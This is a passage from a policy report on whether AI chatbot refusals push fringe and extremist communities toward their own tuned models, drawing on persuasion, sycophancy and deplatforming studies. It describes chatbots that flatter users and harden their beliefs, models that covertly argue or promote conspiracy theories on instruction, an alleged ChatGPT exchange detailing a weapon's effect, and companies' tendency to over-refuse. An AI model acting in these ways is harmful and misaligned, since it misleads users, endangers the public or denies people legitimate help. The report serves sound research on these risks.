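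The Christchurch Call Foundation built a benchmark called Elevate to test 11 chatbots in similar conversations. The foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. An AI plays the vulnerable user over several turns, Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* A panel that includes people who work with former extremists checks that the scenarios are realistic.

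In an interview with Jankowicz (2026) in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Mackenzie Rice of the foundation describes two kinds of scenario in the Elevate benchmark. When the user is looking for information, Elevate tests whether the chatbot notices risks that should make it refuse or hold something back. When the user is expressing a grievance, it tests whether the chatbot can respond without escalating the user's ideology, so the benchmark doesn't treat refusal as the safe answer in every case.

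A chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges give it a failing grade. The foundation didn't require unanimity because people disagree about where venting ends and risk begins, and Rice doesn't think the first version has got every boundary right.

Both projects evaluate chatbots' replies. They can't show how those replies would affect a real person's beliefs, because the users were analysts in one project and software in the other.

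### Chatbots that agree with the user

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured people's attitudes in three experiments using sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and agree with them. The experiments had 3,285 participants in total.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the experiments were designed. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot was instructed to affirm their views on gun control, another's was instructed to question them, and a third's had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

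Talking to an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to a disagreeable one did the opposite. Given the choice, people preferred the agreeable chatbot. They also thought it was unbiased and the disagreeable one was highly biased.

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave one-sided facts about the topic, while others only validated the participant or disagreed. The facts caused most of the change in attitudes, and the validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable.

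This suggests that a flat-earth chatbot that just says "great point" would be pleasant to use but wouldn't change its users' beliefs much. One that gave them arguments about the horizon and flight paths would probably have more effect. A model like Neo, trained on over 100,000 articles from the movement, should have plenty of material for such arguments.

An article by the United Nations University describes a mathematical model in which an agreeable chatbot misleads even a perfectly rational user. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows roughly how this could happen:

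new odds = old odds × P(agrees | true) / P(agrees | false)

Suppose a member thinks there is a 20% chance that a theory is true, which is odds of 1 to 4. They assume that a chatbot would agree with a true theory 80% of the time and with a false one 40% of the time, so each agreement doubles the odds. If they count four agreements as separate pieces of evidence, the odds reach 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement provides no evidence, and the member's estimate should still be 20%.

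Members who know that the forum built its chatbot to agree with them have good reason to discount what it says. It is unclear how many would, because participants in these experiments mistook agreement for a lack of bias.

Mainstream assistants flatter people too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. But the companies can improve their models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that in long conversations in the ordinary chat window, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did. A forum that has tuned an older open model to agree with its members has no reason to make the same correction.

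### Chatbots that argue about conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what a community's chatbot might do. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each then discussed the theory with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checks.

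The table shows the average change in belief, in points:

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the chatbots were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. But with the first model in the table, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Promotion more often produced a small shift, from thinking a theory unlikely to thinking it might have some truth to it.

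Telling the chatbot to use only true claims made its promotion of the theory about two-thirds less effective, partly because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that sounded suspicious and leaving out the context.

The owners of a conspiracy forum are unlikely to add such an instruction in a form that works. They presumably already believe their claims, so telling the model to be truthful and then training it on those claims would achieve little.

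Costello and colleagues measured belief right after the conversation. They then told the misled participants about the deception and had another chatbot correct the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it started. This is encouraging, but because the correction came so soon, the study can't show how long the false belief would have lasted without one. A member of a flat-earth forum would be unlikely to get a correction within minutes, and might get encouragement from other members instead.

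The evidence on how long debunking lasts is better. In 2024 three of the same researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, reported in *Science* that conversations with a chatbot weakened people's existing belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

### What a member loses by leaving a mainstream assistant

Suppose two undecided people ask the same question about a conspiracy theory, one to an assistant that argues against it and the other to a community's chatbot that argues for it. Going by the first row of the table, they would end up about 26 points apart. Around half of that gap comes from the correction the second person never got.

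An assistant that refuses to discuss the theory doesn't correct it. Earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change in belief among people who talked to a chatbot about something unrelated, and a refusal probably has a similar effect. The person therefore misses the 12-point reduction in belief, and if they then go to the community's chatbot, their belief may rise by 14 points.

When Costello and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations. It refused outright in 16% and argued against the theory in 63%. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. A company can therefore have its model refuse to write propaganda but still discuss the subject.

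Mainstream assistants already offer counterarguments to fringe beliefs fairly often. In tests by Dukić and colleagues, mainstream chatbots declined to continue with the subject in only about 2% of replies. Most refusals that annoy fringe communities are probably refusals to write something, such as a Facebook post. A member who stops using an assistant because of such a refusal also loses a source of counterarguments.

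But the loss may be small for most people who leave. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Someone who leaves ChatGPT because they think it is a propaganda tool probably would not have believed its arguments, and may trust the forum's chatbot more.

Many members would never have discussed the belief with an assistant anyway. Suppose 1,000 people leave an assistant, and 100 of them would otherwise have discussed the belief with it and moved by 12 points each. The average loss across all 1,000 is 1.2 points. Some of those 100 might also have kept pressing until the assistant agreed with them, as the conspiracy theorists who post their ChatGPT transcripts do.

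### Can a small model persuade as well as a leading one?

A forum volunteer will usually fine-tune a much smaller model than the ones in these experiments, but there is some evidence that the difference in size matters less than it might seem.

In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* that training a small open model to persuade could make it about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. But they trained it on records of many thousands of persuasive conversations, which a forum wouldn't have. Training a model to express a set of beliefs is also different from training it to change minds, and a model trained on forum posts might mostly learn to insult doubters.

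Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared an open-weight model with a closed one, though neither was small. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was persuasive. In a single conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, it moved people's views by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for the closed model, Claude Sonnet 5. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the real gap between the models could be small.

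A weak model may be quite well suited to promoting conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues think that chatbots persuade mainly by producing many apparent facts, which people can't check during the conversation. Their chatbots made about a dozen checkable claims per conversation. Small models often make things up, but this is a much less serious fault in a chatbot that argues for a flat Earth than in one that gives tax advice. Made-up claims would still be a problem if they contradicted the community's own doctrine.

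Instead of using a small model, a community could instruct a leading one to argue for its beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed instructions to promote conspiracy theories. This is getting harder for violent movements. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of plainly harmful things, although Google's Gemini had got worse. A violent group may therefore need an altered open model more than flat-earthers do.

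### What happens in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a particular topic. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and gave it to 3,160 American voters. After a four-week trial period, they randomly divided users into three groups for eight weeks. The first group used an ordinary assistant. The second used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third used the ordinary assistant, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

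Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

One reason for the difference is that the covert assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. When the subject came up, the assistant wrote only about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

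Lack of exposure doesn't explain everything. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but weren't any more persuaded. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets may just be weak persuasion, no matter how often people see it.

Some users also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

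A community's chatbot could state its views openly. People would open a flat-earth chatbot knowing that it says the Earth is flat, and many would ask about that, so the single open conversation may be the better comparison. But members would have to want to discuss the subject. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that politics, public policy and social issues together came up in about 6% of US conversations with Claude. If members mostly use the community's chatbot for recipes and emails, it will have few chances to change their beliefs.

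The 21-point shift was also measured right after the conversation, and some of it would presumably fade. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. It faded more slowly than one might expect, and a member who returned to the chatbot every week could renew it.

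In both experiments, people encountered arguments against what they already thought, or at least reasons to reconsider it. A community's chatbot would mostly tell members things they already believe, which leaves less room for their beliefs to shift, since someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can't go up by 14 points.

### How a chatbot differs from a forum

Members of a fringe forum already have plenty of people to agree with. A chatbot also lets them talk in private, at any hour and for as long as they want.

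Dukić and colleagues describe such conversations as closed loops, because nobody else is there to object. They cite earlier research by their institute that found one-to-one conversations matter more in radicalization than general exposure to violent extremist material. That research concerned conversations between people, so its finding may not apply to conversations with software.

Forum members disagree with each other, even if only about details. One flat-earther insists there is a dome and another says there isn't, and a newcomer who reads the argument may start to wonder whether either of them knows. A chatbot tuned to one side would give the same confident answer every time, which could make the community's beliefs look more settled than they are.

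People on a forum perform for one another. One may post an outrageous claim to get a reaction, and another may try to outdo it. A person alone with a chatbot has nobody to impress, which removes one common reason for saying extreme things. The chatbot also can't offer friendship with other members, a reputation to protect or a ride to a protest. A forum is much more useful for collective action, such as the caravans that users of thedonald.win organised.

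Privacy matters most when a member has doubts. Expressing them on a forum can be embarrassing, and other members may treat the doubter as a traitor. The doubter can privately ask a mainstream assistant whether the theory makes sense and get a sceptical answer, whereas the forum's own chatbot would give them another argument for staying.

A chatbot may also draw people away from the forum. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 participants, one of them lasting three weeks, and found that agreeable chatbots changed how people approached their closest relationships. If talking to other people starts to feel like hard work, a quarrelsome forum will feel harder than most. Administrators who build a chatbot to keep members involved could find that members talk to it instead of posting.

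Privacy also makes warning signs harder to spot. People who are planning violence often reveal it on social media first, where another user may report them (Mother Jones, 2026). According to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), existing counterterrorism monitoring did not capture the attacker's use of AI in several recent attacks.

A company that runs an assistant can look for such conversations, though it may not act on them. Windeler and Rice write that OpenAI did not contact local police about the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026, despite recommendations from its safety team. If the model runs on a member's computer, no safety team reviews the conversations.

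### Keeping believers and recruiting newcomers

The experiments on conspiracy theories used people who were undecided, so they are better evidence about recruiting newcomers than about hardening believers. They suggest that a chatbot could be good at recruiting newcomers if they used it. But someone who goes looking for a flat-earth chatbot is probably at least halfway convinced, and few people come across a chatbot on a standalone site by accident, as with a banned forum. Gab tried to get round this by letting people tag its chatbot on X.

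Someone convinced in private doesn't necessarily start recruiting others. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to a chatbot, and to say how likely they were to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post in favour of it fell by about 24 percentage points. When the chatbot was told to argue for the theory, that share rose by only about 9 points with Claude and Grok, and showed no clear difference with Gemini. It fell by about 21 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions. The researchers suggest that people are wary of looking foolish in public. A post in favour of a flat Earth wouldn't look foolish on a flat-earth forum, so this restraint may not apply there.

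Mainstream chatbots may be the bigger danger for people who hold no extreme views yet, because so many more people use them. Dukić and colleagues report that the UK's official reviewer of terrorism legislation also thought mainstream models may pose a greater risk than chatbots made by terrorists. Their main example is the man who broke into Windsor Castle's grounds in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had talked at length with an AI "girlfriend" on Replika, which affirmed his fantasies without promoting any ideology. GNET describes radicalization by chatbot as "exceedingly rare".

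A community's own chatbot would most likely make existing believers more certain, as agreeable chatbots did in the experiments. Even if their positions hardly change, people who are more certain are less likely to leave. The forum in the earlier example, which gains 100 members a month and loses 5% of its membership, settles at 2,000 members. If a chatbot answered enough doubts to cut the monthly loss to 4%, the forum would settle at 2,500 without recruiting any faster.

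The keenest members would probably use the chatbot most and stay longest anyway, so a link between use and staying would not by itself show that the chatbot kept people in the community. An administrator could test for that effect by giving access to a random half of new members and counting how many in each half were still there six months later.

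## How far does the record of platform bans predict what will happen with AI models?

A chatbot's refusal denies a fringe community help with one request, but it doesn't take away the community's audience and meeting place as a platform ban does. Refusals may therefore not lead to the drop in numbers that usually follows a ban, although they could have some of the same harmful effects.

| | Platform ban | Refusal by an AI model |
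|---|---|---|
| What the company withholds | Audience and meeting place | Help with one request |
| Whom it affects | Every member on the same day | Whoever asks, one at a time |
| Cost of leaving | Losing contacts and followers | A few minutes and perhaps a chat history, and users can keep both services |
| Need for other users | High, because an empty forum is useless | None |
| Quality of the substitute | Similar software with fewer people | Usually a weaker model, good enough for essays but less so for technical work |
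| Exposure to newcomers | Falls sharply | Unchanged on the forum, low for a standalone chatbot |
| Visibility to researchers and police | Often lower, though many new sites are public | Almost none if the model runs at home |

### The forum is still there

When Reddit restricted r/The_Donald, members who wanted to keep posting to each other had to move to the new site or find another forum. A flat-earther whom ChatGPT refuses can still complain about it to the same people on their flat-earth forum. They can also keep using ChatGPT for everything else and take only their flat-earth requests to another model.

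*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* links the fall in activity to losing Reddit's distribution, and the rise in toxicity on thedonald.win to losing Reddit's moderation.

An AI assistant gives a fringe community hardly any distribution, because it doesn't introduce flat-earthers to strangers. But it does provide something like moderation, because it argues with people and declines some requests. A member who replaces it with the community's own chatbot loses that moderation, which is also the harm a platform ban does. The community's forum stays as easy to find as before, so the switch brings little of a ban's benefit, which is reducing the community's reach.

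A replacement forum also needs other people. If a fifth of the members move, each finds only a fifth of the old company there. A ban helps by giving everyone a reason to move at the same time. Members meet a chatbot's refusals at different times over months, and some never meet one, so there is no obvious moment for everyone to switch. But they don't need to switch together, since a chatbot works as well for its first user as for its thousandth. Fewer people will have a reason to move than after a ban, but a lack of other users won't drive back those who do.

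Bans can also give members status. *The Unintended Consequences of the Removal of Terrorist Content* (Whittaker and Craanen, 2025) describes how Islamic State supporters on Twitter took a suspension as a sign that someone was trustworthy and had earned their standing. A refusal from an AI model gives less status, because it happens in private and anyone can get one by asking how to build a bomb. Members can still post screenshots of refusals as proof of censorship, but they have lost much less than a community whose forum has closed.

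People who move to another platform after a ban may also meet more extreme people there. According to Whittaker and Craanen, some Trump supporters joined more extreme Telegram channels after Parler shut down, and violent extremists were trying to recruit them there. Someone who downloads a model to their own computer doesn't meet anyone, unless they found the model through such a channel.

The record of bans is more useful for predicting who will use a community's chatbot and who will build it. The keenest members will probably try it first, and somebody who already runs a website will probably make it. The advice to ban a community early, before it has enough members to start its own site, is less useful because a single volunteer can make a chatbot, however small the community is.

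### Fewer posts, but worse ones

A community that shrinks can still do more harm in total if what remains is bad enough. If a share s of its activity remains, and the average harm per unit of activity is multiplied by m, then:

harm after / harm before = s × m

Total harm falls only if s × m is below 1. Right after r/The_Donald moved, daily posts were at 45% of their earlier level (s = 0.45), and the toxic share of posts was 1.42 times what it had been (m = 1.42). The product is 0.64, so the number of toxic posts per day fell by about a third.

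For Infowars, s was about 0.51. *Weighing the Value and Risks of Deplatforming* (Greer, 2020) cites a New York Times analysis in which Infowars' daily views fell from about 1.4 million to 715,000 after YouTube and Facebook banned it. Each remaining view would have to do nearly twice as much harm as before to cancel out that drop.

The figure of 0.64 is rough, and it changes a lot depending on what is counted and when:

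| r/The_Donald | s | m | s × m |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts, right after the move | 0.45 | 1.42 | 0.64 |
| Only posts about the community's targets, right after the move | 0.25 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| All posts after 120 days, on the fitted trends | 1.04 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| All posts after 120 days, if toxicity stayed at its new level | 1.04 | 1.42 | 1.5 |

The second row is lower because the 42% rise in toxicity applies only to posts that mention the community's fixations, such as Democrats or antifa. Members used those words 44% less after the move, so there were probably fewer such posts. The row assumes that the posts became rarer at the same rate as the words. In the last two rows, harm is higher than before the ban because the fitted line brings posting back to its old level. But much of that recovery probably came from the George Floyd protests, so the first two rows are probably closer to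 the effect of Reddit's action.

All four rows assume that harm rises in proportion to toxic posts, which nobody has shown. The researchers write that they can't tell whether halving a community's posts would be good if each user became 10% more toxic. The formula gives 0.55 for that case, but answering the question would require a better measure of harm.

Averages are especially misleading about violence, because so few people commit it. If ten of a forum's 10,000 members might one day attack someone, and a ban drives away 5,500 of the others, membership falls by more than half but all ten remain. For violence, s is then 1, and m depends on how those ten react.

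If a community only faces refusals, s will probably stay near 1 for every kind of harm, because its forum is still open. Refusals might reduce activity slightly. If members write a tenth of their posts with an assistant and refusals prevent half of those, s is 0.95. A rise of only about 5% in harm per post would then cancel the benefit. To do much good, a restriction therefore has to reduce m, by denying people help that would have made them more harmful.

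### Ten thousand imagined members

The table turns the chain of claims from the start of this report into a rough forecast for 10,000 members of an imaginary forum, all of whom use a mainstream assistant. The percentages are invented and meant only to show how much the forecast depends on them.

| Step | Low: share | Low: people left | High: share | High: people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet a refusal they care about | 10% | 1,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
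| Take those requests elsewhere because of it | 2% | 20 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Choose the community's own model | 5% | 1 | 30% | 300 |
| Keep using it | 20% | 0.2 | 60% | 180 |
| Change their beliefs or gain an ability | 10% | 0.02 | 40% | 72 |

The community's model would change about one person for every fifty forums of this size under the low assumptions, and 72 people per forum under the high ones.

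The high assumptions seem generous. About 23% of r/The_Donald's regular posters turned up on the new site after losing the old one, so 20% is high for people who have only received an irritating answer. The low assumptions may be too low at the third step if the forum's owner puts a link to the chatbot at the top of every page.

The second step has the widest range, a factor of ten, and the least direct evidence. A study that followed users across services for a few months after their requests were refused would narrow the forecast more than another count of uncensored models.

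Multiplying the steps also assumes they are independent, which they probably aren't. Someone who cares enough to leave an assistant over a refusal is more likely than most to choose the community's chatbot and keep using it. If the 20 leavers in the low case were all devoted members, perhaps half would choose the chatbot and four-fifths of those would keep using it, leaving eight regular users instead of 0.2. But devoted members already hold the community's beliefs, so the chatbot would have less to change.

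The forecast leaves out people who would use the community's chatbot even if the mainstream assistant never refused them. If the forum's owner advertises the chatbot and 3% of members start using it out of curiosity or loyalty, relaxing the mainstream assistant's rules wouldn't bring those 300 users back. Anyone who attributes a community chatbot's popularity to refusals would need to subtract these users first.

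The leavers can be weighed against the benefits of refusing everyone else:

harm after / harm before = (1 − f) × d + f × k

f is the share of members who take their requests elsewhere because of refusals, and k is how harmful those people are afterwards compared with before. d is the same ratio for everybody else. It is below 1 if refusals deny them help they would have used to do harm.

Suppose refusals make the people who stay 1% less harmful on average, so d is 0.99. In the low case, where 20 people leave, each would have to become about six times as harmful to cancel that benefit. In the high case, where 1,000 leave, each would have to become only 9% more harmful. If refusals don't reduce harm at all among those who stay, d is 1, and any increase in harm among those who leave raises total harm.

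This calculation counts everyone who leaves, including those who choose a permissive commercial assistant or an uncensored model. In the high case, those two groups together outnumber the people who choose the community's own model by more than two to one, so a forecast limited to community-tuned models would omit most of the people who leave.

### Losing sight of dangerous people

The best argument against restrictions is that they send people where nobody can correct or observe them. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, an assistant that argued back lowered belief by about 12 points. People who stop asking the assistant about conspiracy theories don't get those counterarguments, and the company that runs it doesn't see what they ask elsewhere.

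Police have caught some dangerous people because of what they wrote online. Greer gives the example of Conor Climo. His online conversations and support for the extremist group Feuerkrieg Division led police to search his home, where they found bomb-making materials. Whittaker and Craanen mention Lloyd Gunton, who asked his Instagram followers, "Cardiff, are you ready for our terror?" Police arrested him before he could carry out an attack.

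Whittaker and Craanen cite two studies in which terrorists who used social media were less likely to succeed in their plots than those who didn't. In a third, people radicalised offline were three times as likely to succeed as those radicalised online. Whittaker and Craanen argue that removing extremists from large platforms reduces the number of people they can recruit, but also pushes them towards services that can't or won't share data with police.

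These studies don't show that removal makes plots succeed. People who announce an attack on Instagram are probably careless in other ways, and might fail just as often if they used an encrypted app. Whittaker and Craanen also acknowledge that it is hard to establish a causal link between online echo chambers and political violence.

Police and companies could lose more information about each person who leaves a mainstream AI model than about each person who leaves a social network. A conversation on an encrypted app involves at least one other person, who might be an informant or might get worried and call the police. A model on a home computer involves nobody else, and there is no company to receive a warrant. If the person still uses ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, OpenAI keeps a customer but sees only those tasks.

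The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows that a company can detect an attacker's account and still may not prevent the attack. The shooting killed eight people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the attacker's account and staff had then reviewed it. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, but didn't tell the police because staff hadn't found credible and imminent planning. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now report the same account.

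OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The number alone doesn't show how many of the people referred were planning anything, or how many dangerous users OpenAI missed.

People who stay with a mainstream assistant won't necessarily be corrected either. The Canadian Press's *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes alleged exchanges in which ChatGPT told the attacker in vivid terms how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If the account is accurate, the attacker would have been better off with a refusal.

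The argument is also weaker for refusals than for post removals. Deleting an extremist's posts may deprive outside investigators of evidence, but when an assistant declines a request, the company still has the request and can act on it. The company loses information only if the user then goes elsewhere.

Some users will leave because the company monitors them, regardless of what it refuses. AI Dungeon's players were angry about the filter, but also about staff reading their stories. A careful plotter who learns of 200 police referrals has a better reason to download a model than someone whose request was declined, and fewer refusals wouldn't keep that plotter on ChatGPT.

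If people switched from ChatGPT to their own models, researchers would lose less than police, because researchers already can't read private ChatGPT conversations. But they would find it harder to tell whether people are leaving than they did with platform bans. Greer cites an analysis by the ADL and the Network Contagion Research Institute, which found that Gab's percentage of new members more than doubled in months when Twitter carried out mass bans. Nobody can do the same count for models that run on people's own computers.

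### The case for making it harder

Carelessness should make some extremists easier to obstruct as well as easier to catch. Whittaker and Craanen write that would-be terrorists are often reckless. Someone who doesn't bother to hide a plan from their Instagram followers may not bother to install a model and learn to use it. Kiwi Farms lost about half its visits when readers had to put up with outages and changes of address, though most of those readers only wanted gossip. Commercial services that offer uncensored models in a web browser make the obstacle much smaller for anyone who knows about them.

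People who lose an account may also keep using the familiar service instead of looking for a more permissive one, though this is based on only one case. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who open new accounts, but according to O'Leary's letter, it missed a second ChatGPT account that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had used.

People who do switch will often get a weaker model. About 41% of the uncensored-model repositories that 10a Labs counted hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A model that size can write a pamphlet, but it is more likely to make mistakes in a long technical task such as helping someone build a weapon, where even a small mistake could make the weapon fail.

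A restriction can be worthwhile even if some people get round it. Imagine that 100 people ask mainstream assistants for help with an attack and are refused. Ninety give up or get nothing usable, and ten find an uncensored model that helps them. The refusals have moved those ten out of sight of the police, who might have caught some of them by reading their chats. But hardly anyone would defend the alternative, which is to help all 100 and hope that the police reach every one in time.

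This argument is strongest for requests where the help itself is dangerous and hard to find elsewhere. It is much weaker for a flat-earth essay, because flat-earthers who give up on getting one from ChatGPT are still just as convinced, and most of them can write it themselves.

### Narrow or broad refusals?

People who worry about being less able to observe fringe communities should want AI models to refuse only a narrow range of requests. Whittaker and Craanen recommend a similar approach for social platforms. They would remove illegal material but leave borderline material up on platforms that cooperate with the authorities, while making it less prominent and adding opposing views.

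Their example is BitChute, a British video site with a lot of hateful content. Since 2020 it has removed all the terrorist material that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism has reported to it. They suggest that closing the site or making it much stricter could push its users towards places where extremists recruit. They admit that the example is partly hypothetical, because BitChute may not want to do the rest of what they propose.

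For an AI company, this would mean refusing to help with explosives but agreeing to write a flat-earth essay. Any note on the evidence added to the essay would need some care, because Whittaker and Craanen warn that people who feel someone is trying to change their minds may hold their original view more strongly.

The same reasoning counts against closing accounts. A company could instead refuse a user's dangerous requests, report the user to police and leave the account open so that it can see what they do next. OpenAI gave up that chance when it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and found their second account only after the attacker's name became public. But a company that knowingly keeps serving a dangerous person takes on a serious responsibility, and watching the account would have achieved nothing unless OpenAI had also told someone.

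People who think that refusals do good by making things harder can support broader rules, but only where a refusal withholds something that matters. Few people ask for help with a bomb, so f is small, and the substitutes are worse, so d may be well below 1. Many more members of a flat-earth forum will want a flat-earth essay, so f could be larger, and they can get one in minutes from a more permissive assistant, so d is almost exactly 1. On these grounds, there is little reason to refuse the essay.

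Hateful propaganda falls between the two. A racist whom ChatGPT refuses can write a leaflet without it, so refusing one leaflet doesn't prevent much. Writing 500 versions in ten languages is much harder without a model, so refusing that request could reduce the number of leaflets, at least until the racist finds an open-weight model that will write them. A company may also refuse simply because it doesn't want to produce such material, whatever the user does next.

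Companies have an incentive to refuse too much. Under EU rules, platforms must remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, and those that persistently fail to can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. Whittaker and Craanen point out that there is no matching penalty for removing lawful material by mistake. AI companies face a similar imbalance in publicity, because a chatbot's part in a massacre gets international news coverage that a refusal to help a history teacher doesn't.

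*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is tightening what ChatGPT tells people about weapons and past mass attacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will provide less information about past attacks even when it is available elsewhere online, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. The limits cover reconstructions of attacks, including the equipment used and how the attackers got it.

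This rule will affect historians, journalists and students as well as people who idolise mass shooters. Much of what it withholds is in news reports, so it may not deny a determined attacker much. The part that withholds how attackers obtained their weapons is easier to defend, because a copycat would want that information and having it in one place would save them some work.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that people could misuse when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. It is working to apply the same stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if their chats show no such signs. For adults, the restriction is narrow in another way, because it depends on what they have recently written, and it would probably annoy far fewer of them than a rule about a whole subject. But OpenAI has to recognise the right people, and it can't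 recognise those who already take their violent questions to another model.
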